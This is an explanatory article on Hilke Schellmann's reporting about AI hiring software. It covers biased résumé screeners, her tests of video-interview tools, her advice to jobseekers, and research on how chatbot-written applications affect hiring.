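# Hilke Schellmann on generative AI in job applications and recruiting

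## Schellmann's reporting and automated hiring before ChatGPT

Hilke Schellmann is an investigative reporter and an associate professor of journalism at New York University. Her book *The Algorithm*, published in January 2024, examines the software that employers use to hire, monitor, promote and fire people. Its main findings concern older software that only scores and sorts. The book came out a little over a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that runs on a large language model (LLM). An LLM learns from large amounts of text and can then write, summarise and judge text. It is one form of generative AI, which produces new text, images, audio or video. Schellmann has since commented often on how generative AI affects job applications, and her comments on chatbots build on the book's findings. At first, she thought generative AI gave applicants a little power.

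Schellmann was already an established reporter when she turned to AI. Her faculty page, New York University's *Hilke Schellmann*, lists an Emmy for the documentary *Outlawed in Pakistan* and an investigation of student debt for VICE on HBO. Her reporting on hiring began by chance in late 2017, when she took a Lyft from a conference in Washington to the train station and the driver mentioned that a "robot" had just interviewed him for a job as an airport baggage handler. She says in *AI + Hiring*, a podcast from the law firm Orrick, that the robot phoned him and asked three questions, and she now thinks it was a recorded voice. A few months later she heard a former official of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the US agency that enforces the law on job discrimination, express concern about algorithms that count absences from work, because mothers and people with disabilities are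 absent most. In April 2018, she watched the company HireVue present software that analysed applicants' facial movements and tone of voice to judge how well they matched a role. She told the business news site Quartz that it seemed like magic until she asked about the science and found none. She followed with a Wall Street Journal video that September, a series for MIT Technology Review in 2021, and then the book, for which she spoke to more than two hundred people, according to an interview with Knight Science Journalism (2024).

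### Why employers bought the software

Schellmann attributes automated hiring to the volume of applications, which she traces to the job boards of the early 2000s. Monster, LinkedIn and ZipRecruiter let people apply with a click, so they applied for far more jobs. In Welcome to the Jungle's *Hilke Schellmann exposes the flaws in AI that control your next job* (2024), she says Google receives about 3 million applications a year and IBM around 5 million, and that Goldman Sachs received over 200,000 for a single summer's internships "a few summers back".

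These are companies' own totals as she recalls them, and the Goldman Sachs figure varies from "over 220,000" on the podcast Pioneers of AI to "over 100,000" in TED Radio Hour's *How companies use AI to choose who gets hired and fired* (2025). She gives no year for Google or IBM, so those two numbers alone are not enough to establish that the flood of applications came before ChatGPT. The dates of the software are better evidence. TED Radio Hour dates big employers' first use of AI in hiring to roughly 2015, and HireVue was demonstrating its product to recruiters in 2018. In Leading People's *Could AI Be Screening Out the Talent You Need?*, Schellmann says that companies had been complaining about too many applications for twenty years, so employers already considered the system overloaded before ChatGPT.

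### What happens to an application

An uploaded résumé usually goes to an applicant tracking system, the software an employer uses to store and manage applications. Schellmann calls it a sophisticated spreadsheet. Many of these systems now include a résumé screener, software that reads résumés and scores, ranks or rejects them.

The first step is parsing, which IESE Business School describes as turning the résumé into structured data, with separate fields for name, contact details, education, work experience and skills. Information can get lost at this step, before any evaluation. According to a summary by New England Public Media (2025), Schellmann advises applicants to avoid images, multiple columns, unusual fonts and special characters because they confuse the software.

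The software then makes a comparison, commonly in one of two ways. The simpler way is to measure keyword overlap, the share of the job description's terms that also appear in the résumé. If a résumé contains fourteen of a description's twenty relevant terms, the overlap is 70%. A high overlap shows that the applicant used the employer's vocabulary, but not how well they can do any of the things listed. Schellmann's example is the programming language Python, which practically every applicant for a developer's job will list, whether beginner or expert.

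The other way is to compare applicants with current employees. The employer picks perhaps 50 or 100 people it considers successful and feeds their résumés to the software, which finds what they have in common and compares each new résumé with that pattern. Schellmann thinks employers choose this method because they hope to find some hidden quality that their best people share. She told Orrick that it was probably the most common method, though on Leading People she said that a lot of tools simply match keywords.

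Either comparison produces scores, which the software uses to rank applicants or sort them into groups. Daniel Greene, a researcher who appears in University of Maryland College of Information's *The talent textbook*, describes green, yellow and red folders that human recruiters then review. In Greene's view, a person still makes the final hiring decision, while the software automates the rejection of everyone in the red folder. Outsiders can rarely tell which of these functions an employer has turned on.

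An employee-matching screener is an example of what Schellmann calls predictive AI. It learns from past cases and outputs a number rather than text. In January 2024, at the height of public excitement about chatbots, she told Knight Science Journalism that the models used most in hiring had hardly changed in about five years and were only packaged differently. With an LLM, a recruiter can instead provide a job description and a résumé and ask in ordinary words for an assessment, without supplying examples of past employees. UNU Campus Computing Centre's *AI-Assisted CV Screening*, which documents a United Nations University prototype, reports that many organisations are now exploring language models for this work. Because both kinds of software are called "AI screening", people can easily apply a finding about one to the other by mistake. An LLM may well have biases of its own, but it won't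 have learned them from one company's résumés.

### Her tests of interview software

Some employers add a one-way video interview, in which the applicant records answers to preset questions with no interviewer present. Software transcribes the answers and scores the words, and some products have also scored the voice. Schellmann wondered how these tools would treat people with accents or speech disabilities. Vendors had assured her that if the software couldn't decipher someone, the employer would get an error message and a human would step in.

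Schellmann set up a fake job and applied for it. MIT Technology Review's *We tested AI interview tools. Here’s what we found* (July 2021) describes her first round of tests, on two products, myInterview and Curious Thing. *Keeping Humans in the Loop* (Selinger, 2024), a review of her book, gives a fuller set of myInterview scores.

| What the tool received | Tool | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant answers in English | myInterview | 83% match |
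| Answers suited to a different job, in journalism | myInterview | 82% match |
| A Wikipedia entry on psychometrics, read in Chinese by a student | myInterview | 80% match |
| A synthetic voice | myInterview | 79% match |
| The same Wikipedia entry, read in German | myInterview | 73% match |
| "I love teamwork", repeated as every answer | myInterview | 71% match |
| Relevant answers in English | Curious Thing | 8.5 out of 9 for English |
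| The Wikipedia entry, read in German | Curious Thing | 6 out of 9 for English, twice |

On myInterview, the scores for a serious interview and for one sentence repeated over and over differed by twelve points. Such scores mean little without other people's for comparison, but MIT Technology Review reported that the German reading put Schellmann in the top half of everyone the reporters had asked to apply. The software had transcribed the German as English words, which produced gibberish. The test with the synthetic voice checked whether the software could detect that no person was speaking, and the software failed to do so.

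Clayton Donnelly, a psychologist working with myInterview, said the algorithm had drawn personality traits from her voice and had not scored the content of her answers. That would explain the German result but hardly justify it. Fred Oswald, an organisational psychologist at Rice University, told the magazine that intonation is no basis for hiring. By Selinger's account, HireVue stopped analysing features such as tone and pauses in 2021 and conceded that they had added little predictive value. Curious Thing's co-founder, Han Xu, replied that nobody had tested the system in German before and called the result a valuable data point.

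Schellmann says that her tests "aren't exactly comprehensive or academic". She ran only a handful, with one or two attempts at each and mostly the same person speaking. They are enough to show that nonsense can score well, but measuring how often these tools misjudge real applicants would require following many applicants and seeing how they did at work. The safeguard that vendors had promised did exist in some form, since silence triggered an error message. The products have also changed. In 2024, a myInterview sales representative told Selinger that the company did not use voice analysis to infer traits such as enthusiasm. Schellmann has since worked with computer scientists on larger, peer-reviewed audits, and she reports that they found unfair treatment of people with accents and with one particular speech disability.

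### Baseball, softball and Thomas

Her best-known examples of bias concern résumé screeners. One screener added points for the word "baseball" on a résumé and deducted them for "softball", though neither sport was relevant to the job. In the United States, mostly men play baseball and mostly women play softball, so the hobby worked as a proxy, a seemingly neutral feature that stands in for a trait such as gender. Schellmann infers that the employer trained the tool on the résumés of a mostly male staff, which mentioned baseball often and softball seldom, and that the software treated the difference as a sign of success.

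Another screener favoured people called Thomas, probably because the company already employed several. Others gave higher scores for the name Jared combined with high-school lacrosse, or for the word "Canada". Publishers Weekly's 2023 review of her book *The Algorithm* describes a tool that predicted success for anyone named "Thomas or Elsie", which suggests that some of these patterns are coincidental and have little to do with gender. The software relies only on correlations, so it cannot dismiss a first name as irrelevant the way a recruiter would.

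Deleting names and pronouns does not solve the problem, because a proxy can turn up almost anywhere. Job platforms recommend candidates to recruiters partly on how likely they are to apply, which they judge from behaviour on the site. Men on average answer recruiters' messages more often than women do, so a platform can recommend more men even if it has no information about gender. Walmart's former heads of talent acquisition told Schellmann they had found that people with a friend in a store stayed in the job longer, and had considered making this a hiring criterion. It predicted well in a pilot, but the applicants with such friends were mostly Asian American, while African American applicants mostly had none.

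US guidelines include a rough check called the four-fifths rule, which says each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the rate for the group with the highest rate. If 50 of every 100 men pass a screen, at least 40 of every 100 women should pass. One lawyer told Schellmann about a tool that never met this standard in its pilot, although the vendor built several versions.

Schellmann learned of the suspicious words from lawyers and auditors whom employers had hired to inspect the tools. In Publishers Weekly's *Getting Hired in the AI Age* (2023), she says she had "seen" screeners that preferred people named Thomas, but in Quartz she credits another evaluator. John Scott of the consulting firm APTMetrics found problems in all five résumé screeners he examined, and Ken Willner, a former employment lawyer, found problematic variables in about a quarter of his. Neither figure can be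 generalised to the whole market, because employers decide which tools outsiders see, and those tools may be better or worse than average. The individual cases can't be checked either, because many of the lawyers had signed agreements not to name the vendor or the client. The exception is Amazon, which publicly acknowledged that its own screener penalised résumés containing the word "women". Amazon had trained the tool on ten years of résumés, mostly from men, and eventually shelved it. All these screeners were built before LLMs were used in recruiting.

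Even so, Schellmann told Publishers Weekly that she did not want a return to the "human-biased old system" of people reading résumés, and on TED Radio Hour she said that attempts to train the bias out of interviewers mostly fail. Her particular worry about software is its scale. In unSILOed Podcast's *Episode 488*, she argues that one prejudiced manager can hire only so many people in a year, while a biased screening tool may process every résumé a company receives, which can mean millions. But one tool is also much easier to test and repair than a thousand managers, and Schellmann does think the remedy will have to be partly technological. She says she can't tell whether existing tools choose better than people do, because nobody has published a long-term comparison. She would like to run that study herself, but as of December 2024 no company had agreed to take part.

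## 2023 to 2024: chatbots as help for applicants

When *The Algorithm* came out, interviewers asked Schellmann what applicants could do about hiring software, and one of her answers was to use a chatbot. She told Quartz that for a lot of people it was "really empowering" to have ChatGPT proofread a résumé or draft a cover letter, and that generative AI had "changed the power balance just a little bit".

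The psychologist Tomas Chamorro-Premuzic, who had tried personality-profiling software with Schellmann, made a bolder version of the claim in June 2023. NYSSCPA's *Generative AI Tools Help Job Candidates Fill Out Applications* (2023), a summary by New York's society of accountants, reports his view that much of the recent improvement in AI was on the candidate's side. He had just hired someone who admitted that a chatbot had written the whole application, including the CV and cover letter.

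In spring 2024, on the careers podcast Career Club Live, Schellmann gave her fullest account of the modest ways chatbots could help applicants. She called ChatGPT "a Grammarly on steroids", after the grammar checker. She said it could polish a résumé or a letter, especially for someone whose first language isn't English, as long as the applicant checked that it hadn't invented anything. It could also list the most common interview questions and suggest answers. The applicant could then rehearse on a practice tool to get used to talking to a camera with nobody there.

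She gives her reasons for thinking this fair only in passing, across the same interviews. Employers automated first, and she calls applicants "forced consumers" because someone who wants a job can't very well refuse the link to an automated interview. If the software rejects them, they have no chance to explain themselves to a person. Vocational counsellors told her that they never heard back when they asked employers for adjustments for disabled applicants. She also repeated a joke from the job platforms that companies use AI to read the letters and applicants use AI to write them, so let the better AI win. In early 2024 she thought the joke made some applicants feel empowered. In 2025 she told it again on WNYC's *AI in the Job Market* and called it "a little sad".

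This seems right to me as a fairness argument for letting applicants use chatbots, since employers can hardly object to a tool they use themselves. But applicants compete mostly with other applicants, who also have ChatGPT.

### Her advice to applicants

Most of her practical advice is about the employer's software, and it changed little between 2024 and 2025. She recommends a résumé that is easy to parse, with one column, clear text, short sentences and a separate, labelled section that lists skills in bullet points. In Tech & Learning's *How to Help Students Overcome AI Hiring Algorithms*, she says the skills section helps the software "ingest their skills correctly". On WNYC she added that it should include soft skills, because many companies now look more at skills than at degrees.

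She prefers numbers to descriptions because software handles them more easily. "Cut processing time by 30%" is better than "improved efficiency", and a nurse might include a licence number that a computer can look up. The old one-page limit no longer matters, since software reads every page. Applicants can also check the parsing on the many company websites that fill in a form from an uploaded résumé. If the work history lands in the wrong box, the employer's system has probably misread it. Applicants can still bring a colourful two-column résumé to the interview.

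Schellmann suggests that applicants account for employment gaps on the résumé, for instance with freelance work or the care of a parent. She cites a survey of more than 2,000 employers by Joseph Fuller of Harvard Business School. By her account, almost half of the companies using screening software had set it to reject anyone with a break of more than six months. For automated video interviews, she recommends longer answers, which give the software more to score.

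Schellmann's other advice is about getting a person to look at the application. She recommends applying through the company's own website, because many recruiters told her that they check their own system before the job boards, according to New England Public Media. She also suggests finding out who is hiring and sending that person a short message on LinkedIn. She concedes that recruiters find this controversial, but mentions a software developer who had sent 146 applications and made progress only by writing to recruiters directly. Contacting recruiters this way presumably works best while few applicants do it.

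### How much overlap?

Her keyword advice has changed. She advises applicants to use the job description's exact words rather than synonyms, because a basic screener may not recognise that "client success" and "customer success" are the same thing. She recommends Jobscan, a service that measures the overlap between a résumé and a job description as a percentage.

Around the time her book was published, Schellmann advised applicants to aim for a 60 to 80% match between their résumé and the job description (Tech & Learning), or 60 to 85% (Career Club Live). In 2025 her figure was 80 to 90% (WNYC and New England Public Media's summary). All three ranges include 80%, so the change is smaller than it first looks, and she gives no reason for it. She has consistently warned against a 100% match because some screeners will conclude that the applicant copied the job description and throw the résumé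 out.

Little evidence supports either range. Schellmann called the lower one a "general consensus" on Career Club Live. Jobscan generally recommends a score of 80%, though in a video guide to its reports it recommends 75% or higher. Both figures are the vendor's targets for its own score, and an employer's software may calculate scores quite differently.

*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) studies cover letters on Freelancer.com, a marketplace for short remote jobs. It scores each letter from 0 to 1 by how closely its vocabulary matches the job post, giving more weight to words that are rare in other texts. Before the platform introduced an AI writing tool, the average score was about 0.11, so a target of 0.8 would make no sense on this scale. Still, a letter one standard deviation more tailored than another had about a 17% better chance of winning the job. This supports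 Schellmann's general advice to match the employer's language, but not any particular percentage. Her thresholds are also meant for software, whereas on Freelancer.com people read the letters.

### Whether the help works

During Schellmann's WNYC appearance, Carla called in from Garfield, New Jersey. She had spent a couple of months applying for jobs without success. Then friends of her husband recommended AI tools that matched her experience to the job description. She got more interviews, and within a couple of weeks she had a job in medical devices.

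Schellmann said she had heard from many applicants in Carla's position and agreed that such tools could be "absolutely helpful". Carla's account may well be right, but someone who has been looking for months may be about to find work anyway, and people the tools didn't help have less reason to phone a radio station. Testing whether the help made the difference requires giving it to some applicants and withholding it from others.

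The largest experiment of this kind took place before ChatGPT existed. *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires* (van Inwegen, Munyikwa and Horton, 2023, cited by later researchers under the name Wiles) covers 480,948 people who joined an online labour market in June and July 2021. A randomly chosen half got a writing assistant in the box where they described themselves. It underlined mistakes and suggested corrections, but unlike a chatbot it didn't write the text for them.

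Among people who completed a profile and got the platform's approval, about 3.1% of those without the assistant found work in their first month. The assistant raised that share by 8%, or roughly one extra hire for every 400 people who had it. People with the assistant didn't send more applications or ask for more money, so the better writing probably made the difference.

The researchers also wanted to know whether polished writing tricks employers into hiring weaker people. If it did, employers should have been less satisfied with hires who had the assistant, but average ratings were nearly the same, at 8.84 out of 10 with it and 8.835 without. The researchers conclude that clearer writing helps employers see what an applicant can do.

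The experiment is good evidence for the use Schellmann describes, in which software cleans up an applicant's own text. More than 80% of the jobseekers were in countries where English is not the native language, and their spelling improved the most, although the gain in hiring was not detectably larger for them. The experiment is weaker evidence about chatbots. Employers in 2021 had little reason to suspect that software had written an application, and the experiment could not show whether the extra hires came at the expense of other applicants.

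Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues, in *Labor Market Signals*, tested ChatGPT in spring 2024. They gave 137 students at two Dutch universities an hour to write a cover letter for an entry-level job at one of four large companies, including Philips and PwC. Only some could use the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. Two recruiters from the company graded each application without knowing who had used ChatGPT.

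Letters written with ChatGPT got somewhat better grades, by about a fifth of a standard deviation, and the weakest writers gained most. But recruiters were not detectably more likely to invite the students who wrote them to an interview. ChatGPT mainly improved the openings and closings, while the recruiters cared most about the applicant's motivation and the clarity of the writing. The students repeatedly asked for help with the motivation section, but it didn't get noticeably better. The effect on clarity was mixed, since the rate of grammatical errors fell by 39% but the words got longer and the text became harder to read. With only 137 students, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit, and current models write far better than GPT-3.5. Still, the experiment suggests that correct prose helps applicants less when most of them already write well.

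In April 2023, Freelancer.com gave members on its more expensive plans a button that wrote a cover letter for a given job. Cui and colleagues compared workers who had the button with workers who didn't, before and after the launch. Access made letters more tailored. It also appeared to raise the chance that an employer would get in touch by 5.2%, but that result did not hold up in further checks. Most workers sent the draft almost unchanged. A given worker was more likely to get an offer after spending longer editing the letter. This fits Schellmann's advice to check the chatbot's work, though workers may also spend longer on letters for jobs that suit them.

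Meanwhile, the correlation between tailoring a letter and hearing from an employer fell by 52%. It also fell for letters that workers had written without the button. Employers gave more weight to workers' reputation scores on the platform, which newcomers don't have.

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, use data from the same site to explain why. Before LLMs, a proposal one standard deviation more tailored helped a worker as much as bidding $26 less, on jobs where bids ran from $30 to $250. Tailoring took effort, and the workers who made the effort were more likely to complete the job. Once anyone could get a tailored proposal in seconds, tailoring no longer predicted who would finish, and employers stopped paying much for it.

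They then simulated a market in which written applications reveal nothing about ability. Employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Wages fell by 5%. Workers as a group were 4% worse off, even counting the effort they saved on writing, while employers were very slightly better off. This is close to the opposite of a shift in power towards applicants. But the simulation is an extreme case, and Cui and colleagues found no change in actual wages or overall hiring in the months after the button appeared.

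In *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026) estimate from experiments that employers and investors choose 4 to 9% less accurately when applicants and entrepreneurs have access to ChatGPT. Good applicants also lose when employers choose less accurately. Schellmann's "just a little bit" therefore looks about right for someone who writes poorly or in a second language, but doubtful for applicants as a whole.

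### When the help backfires

Some drawbacks were clear before her book came out. Marketplace's *ChatGPT makes job applications a breeze*, from November 2023, mentions a ResumeBuilder survey in which almost half of jobseekers were already using ChatGPT for résumés and cover letters, and those who did reported more interviews. But the career coach Fatemah Mirza, who sometimes used ChatGPT with her own clients, could easily spot some users when she was hiring for her company because they had pasted their prompts into their answers. One applicant included an exchange in which he called the chatbot stupid, and he didn't get the job.

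Even careful users submit applications that sound like everyone else's. An interviewee told Fortune (2025) that employers can't tell applicants apart when AI tailors their letters and résumés. Vanessa Errecarte, who teaches marketing at UC Davis, makes the same complaint in CBS News' *Applicants struggle to stand out as AI hiring tools reshape job search* and advises applicants to add a distinct point of view.

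In December 2024 Schellmann told Welcome to the Jungle that everyone puts more or less the same keywords in their résumés. If enough applicants follow her keyword advice, employers have one more reason to buy software marketed as looking deeper. Some employers were already using a simpler check by late 2023. Thomas Vick of the recruitment firm Robert Half told Marketplace that they were asking candidates to solve a problem at a whiteboard, to make sure that the person was real and could do the job.

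## From 2025: rising application numbers and more automated screening

On WNYC in 2025, Schellmann described hiring as "this AI race on both sides". She said that people who apply for hundreds of jobs without success are often not at fault: "This is just a numbers game, and the numbers are against you." In an NPR article that New England Public Media carried in October 2025, she said that many companies close a posting after 24 hours because they already have hundreds or thousands of résumés.

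Schellmann's most doubtful remark comes from *How AI is shaping the job market*, an episode that the podcast Pioneers of AI first released on 23 October 2024 and replayed in September 2025. She says that everyone is "gaming each other" and asks, "how can we still make quality hires?" In the same conversation she says that ChatGPT gives applicants a little power back, so her emphasis changed more than her opinion did. The two views are compatible, since a chatbot can help the person using it and still make hiring worse overall.

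Journalists often call this an arms race. Stoller (2026) uses the phrase in *Robots screening robots*, and the host Brigid Bergin used it on WNYC. Schellmann does not use it in either interview.

### How the loop works

Paoli (2025), in *‘Trust is at an all-time low for both job seekers and recruiters’*, reports another name for this cycle, the "AI doom loop", from Daniel Chait, chief executive of Greenhouse, which makes applicant tracking systems. Chatbots make applying easier, so people send more applications. Recruiters have the same working hours, so they read a smaller share, and employers use software to sort the rest. Applicants hear back less often, so they apply for even more jobs.

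Suppose 1,000 people are looking for work and there are 100 jobs. If each person sends 5 applications, each job gets an average of 50, and a recruiter who has time for 50 reads them all. If each person sends 20, each job gets an average of 200, and the same recruiter reads a quarter of them. The success rate per application falls from 2% to 0.5%. Employers still hire 100 people, so the average applicant still has a one-in-ten chance of getting a job but sends four times as many applications.

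Applicants who send fewer applications than others are less likely to get a job. If every application is equally likely to succeed, someone who sends 5 while everyone else sends 20 has about a 2.5% chance of a job, while someone who sends 20 when everyone else sends 5 has about a one-in-three chance. It therefore makes sense for each applicant to send more, even though applicants as a group gain nothing from it.

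Something similar happened on Freelancer.com. Galdin and Silbert compare coding jobs there before and after the release of ChatGPT. Their contract with the platform bars them from publishing the actual hiring rates, so the last three rows show values relative to the earlier period, which is set to 1.

| | Before ChatGPT | After |
|---|---|---|
| Applications per job | 29 | 63 |
| Applications the employer considered, per job (estimate) | 12 | 17 |
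| Median time from opening the job post to applying | 42 seconds | 26 seconds |
| Success per application | 1 | 0.45 |
| Share of jobs that led to a hire | 1 | 0.97 |
| Share of jobs completed | 1 | 0.99 |

Employers looked at more applications, but not nearly enough to keep up with the increase. In the worked example the number of applicants was fixed, but here it rose by 46%, while applications per person rose by only 23%. Easier applications may have brought in people who wouldn't otherwise have applied, though the site could also have grown for other reasons. The data cover only the first half of the loop, so they can't show whether employers responded by buying more screening software.

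### How large is the increase?

On Pioneers of AI, Schellmann said recruiters, who already received many résumés, were reporting 50% more, but she called the evidence anecdotal. The Star's *AI sludge has entered the job search*, a New York Times article from June 2025, reports a similar increase on LinkedIn over a later period, with submissions up more than 45% in a year to about 11,000 a minute. The article also supports her remark about postings that close after a day. Katie Tanner, a human resources consultant in Utah, advertised a remote job at a tech company and had 400 applications after 12 hours and 600 after 24. She took the post down at around 1,200 and was still working through them three months later.

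LinkedIn's total would also rise if more people joined the site or more employers advertised there, so the number of applicants per job is a better measure. Fortune (2025) reports that this number had risen by nearly 70% on LinkedIn since 2022. Munis (2026) reports in *‘It feels challenging to break through’* that it had doubled between spring 2022 and January 2026.

Greenhouse's figures are higher. The Economist, in *Job applicants are winning the AI arms race against recruiters* (2026), cites Greenhouse's finding that the average candidate sends 239% more applications than when ChatGPT came out. Royle (2026), in *CEO of the top-rated hiring platform says the job market is so*, reports an average of 254 applicants per job and a 412% rise in applications per recruiter, but does not give a starting date for the rise.

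Applications per recruiter also go up when employers cut recruiters. Gem's *Key takeaways from the 2026 Recruiting Benchmarks Report* says recruiters handle 93% more applications than in 2021, while recruiting teams have shrunk by 14%. If both figures describe the same companies, total applications rose by about two thirds.

All three companies sell tools for managing applicants, so large numbers are good for their business. Greenhouse recently bought a company that makes AI interviews, and LinkedIn offers recruiters an AI agent that suggests top applicants. The increase itself is hardly in doubt, because Galdin and Silbert, who have no such product to sell, also found a doubling. The 412% figure is a much less reliable measure of chatbots' effect.

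The newest data don't show a loop that keeps speeding up, either. Greenhouse's *The Hire Standard* (2026) covers 161.8 million applications to 9,473 companies in the United States up to August 2026. Between January and August, the number of applications stayed flat while hires rose by 27.7%, though eight months is a short period and hiring varies with the season. The odds are still poor, since only 32 of every 1,000 applications lead to a first interview and 5 to a hire, which happens to be the same 0.5% as in the worked example.

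The rise may have other causes besides AI. One-click applying was common long before ChatGPT, so it can't explain a rise after 2022 by itself, but it does let people send a chatbot's text in seconds. The weak job market probably matters more. According to a LinkedIn report cited by the World Economic Forum (2026), global hiring is nearly 20% below its pre-pandemic level, largely because of economic uncertainty and monetary policy. In the worked example, cutting the jobs from 100 to 80 would raise applications per job from 50 to about 63 even without AI. The true effect would be larger, since people who don't find work keep applying.

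The same mixture of causes affects students. Central Washington University's *What 2025 taught us about the labor market* (2026), a post about data from a recruiting platform, counts 23 applications per full-time job from the class of 2026, double the figure for the class of 2023. It attributes the difficulty of finding a first job to several causes, including overhiring in 2021 and 2022 and higher interest rates. Some applications also fail because there is no job to get. According to Axios (2026), Greenhouse's internal data suggest that employers aren't actively trying to fill 18 to 22% of posted jobs in a typical quarter.

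### What an application still tells an employer

More applications would be a smaller problem if recruiters could quickly pick out the good ones. Galdin and Silbert tested whether they still can, using 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024. An LLM graded the written proposals on nine questions, such as whether the worker had clearly read the job post. Total scores ranged from 0 to 18, with extra weight on tailoring. A proposal got no points for tailoring if the worker had pasted nearly the same text into another application.

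The average score rose from 5.2 before ChatGPT to 7.5 in the last months of the data, but the score became less useful to employers. Scoring one standard deviation higher had helped a worker as much as lowering the bid by $26. By 2024, it helped only as much as lowering the bid by about $15. Before ChatGPT, workers who spent longer on a proposal got higher scores, but among proposals written with the platform's own AI tool, those that took less time scored higher. A well-tailored proposal could now be a sign of less effort.

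Cui and colleagues found that the link between tailoring a letter and hearing back weakened by about half. It weakened most among employers who had recently hired for similar work, perhaps because they were quicker to notice that the letters had changed.

In the second part of the Dutch study of cover letters, Abbas Nejad and colleagues asked 401 recruiters to evaluate letters from the first experiment, some written with ChatGPT and some without. Some recruiters learned which letters were written with ChatGPT, while others knew only that some were. Recruiters who had to guess did no better than chance. Knowing made no difference to the average rating, but it led to higher ratings and more invitations for the best letters written without ChatGPT, an advantage good writers lose when they can't prove that they wrote the letter themselves.

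The same researchers estimate an efficiency loss in hiring of at most 0.8%, and Galdin and Silbert estimate a total loss of 1% in a simulation where proposals carry no information. These average losses are small, but able applicants can lose much more. Still, employers on Freelancer.com kept hiring at nearly the old rate, and workers finished the jobs about as often as before. This is some evidence against the most pessimistic answer to Schellmann's question, though LLMs may also have helped weaker coders finish the work. Results from short coding jobs are also little help in predicting whether an employer will be happy with someone after three years.

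Bo Cowgill, discussing *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* on a podcast, argues that under some conditions generative AI can reveal applicants' skill more clearly instead of obscuring it. This could happen if the best applicants also got the most out of the tools.

### Auto-apply tools, hidden text and a deepfake

Auto-apply tools find job postings and submit applications on the applicant's behalf. Unlike someone who pastes a job description into ChatGPT, the applicant doesn't even have to choose the job. Schellmann told Pioneers of AI that these tools can send hundreds of résumés in an hour. Chait told Royle that a tool that applies for every job on Greenhouse costs about $20, and that employers can no longer tell who is seriously interested.

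In an older trick, some applicants list skills they don't have in white text on a white background, which screening software can read but a person can't see. Schellmann says recruiters were already upset about this years ago. The trick relies on keyword matching, not chatbots, and can fail once a recruiter wonders how the applicant got through. Chatbots offer a less obvious way to score well with the software. Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?*, from July 2026, found that two recruitment platforms scored generic AI-written CVs above human-written ones.

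Applicants also use chatbots in one-way video interviews, which usually allow a few minutes to prepare each answer. Schellmann went further and tested an interview tool with a deepfake of her voice. She sat next to the computer, out of the camera's view, and typed answers that software spoke in the imitated voice. The tool ranked her highly and didn't detect that no one was on camera. She doesn't name the tool on the podcast, so this may be the myInterview test in which a synthetic voice got a 79% match. One person's test can't show how often real applicants get away with this.

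Some applicants don't exist. In January 2025 the US Justice Department announced indictments over a scheme to place North Koreans in remote IT jobs at American companies. The Economist reports that Amazon blocked 1,800 applications from North Koreans in December 2025 alone. The consultancy Gartner forecasts that up to a quarter of applicant profiles could be fake by 2028, and accompanies the figure with advice to buy better identity checks.

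Small employers have the problem too. Joe Wilkins of Futurism describes how the news site The Markup advertised for an engineer and got so many fake applicants that it took the ad off the job platforms after a day. One fake applicant claimed to have built The Markup's website. The publication found its engineer after turning to internal outreach and word of mouth.

### AI interviews and referrals

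Some employers limit how many applications one person can submit. OpenAI accepts at most five in six months. Others use AI to talk to applicants as well as to read their résumés. Two thirds of recruiters told LinkedIn that they planned to use AI more for screening calls. The restaurant chain Chipotle's chatbot, Ava Cado, screens applicants and schedules interviews, and the company's chief executive says the chatbot cut hiring time by 75%.

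Chait hopes that AI interviews will stop mass automatic applications. Greenhouse plans to offer every applicant an interview, and he doubts that anyone would send out thousands of applications if they had to sit through an interview for each. This reasoning is sound as long as applicants have to do the interviews themselves. Schellmann's deepfake suggests that they may not have to. The interviews would then take up honest applicants' time and hardly slow down those who use deepfakes.

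Another Greenhouse feature doesn't have this weakness. It lets a jobseeker mark one job a month as their dream job, and Chait says employers hire these applicants at about five times the usual rate. Because the mark is scarce, it is evidence of real interest, as a carefully tailored letter once was. But people presumably choose jobs that suit them, so the mark itself may account for only part of the difference.

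Schellmann doesn't object to AI interviews as such. Dante, a writer and TV producer from Brooklyn, called WNYC to say that an AI interviewer had been "sadly pretty pleasant". It asked about his published short stories, which human interviewers for TV jobs usually ignored, and let him talk for several minutes at a time. Schellmann was glad to hear it and said that AI had brought more structured interviews, in which everyone gets the same questions and an interviewer can't favour someone from their old school. But Dante's interview was pleasant because the questions were about him, which is nearly the opposite of asking everyone the same ones.

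She is more worried about referrals. On WNYC she said companies overwhelmed by applications from job platforms were relying more on recommendations from their own employees, and "might hire the same people again and again because people bring their friends". This can happen without anyone intending it. In Walmart's pilot, for example, the applicants with friends in a store were mostly Asian American.

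In Gem's *The 2026 recruiting benchmarks report is almost here*, referred candidates are 11 times as likely to get the job as people who apply on their own. Some of that gap exists because employees recommend people who suit the job, and some because employers trust their employees' recommendations. Neither helps applicants much if they know nobody at the company. Newcomers to Freelancer.com face a similar problem, since the link between reputation scores and hearing from an employer grew 22% stronger there after the AI writing tool arrived.

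### The case that applicants are winning

The Economist argued in January 2026 that applicants have the advantage over recruiters, because a jobseeker can start using a new tool the same evening, while a recruiter has to ask the boss and the IT department and worry about discrimination and data-protection law. Robert Newry, whose company Arctic Shores sells psychometric tests, tells clients: "In the arms race between you and the candidate, you will lose." Figures from the recruiting-software company Ashby support this view, showing that the time it takes to fill a job has fallen only slightly since 2021 despite the new software.

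Newry is probably right about speed, though he sells an alternative to résumés. But applicants don't necessarily gain when employers make slow progress. Applicants as a group gain only if employers hire more people, pay them more or choose better matches, and Cui and colleagues found no change in total hiring or wages after the writing tool became available on Freelancer.com.

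## 2025 to 2026: testing her warning about opaque rankings

Schellmann's main worry about employers' software is that hardly anyone can say why it ranks one applicant above another. On Leading People, she says that vendors and the employers who buy from them often don't know exactly how the algorithms work. On TED Radio Hour, she calls it "very problematic" that even the people who build a tool often don't know what it bases its predictions on.

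Applicants know even less. Schellmann told Welcome to the Jungle that everyone she spoke to about one-way video interviews had assumed a person would watch the recording. One applicant, whom she calls Sally, was a military veteran with two computer science degrees, but her applications were unsuccessful. Sally suspected that the software had marked her down because she was older, Black and a woman. Schellmann couldn't confirm this because she had no access to the algorithm.

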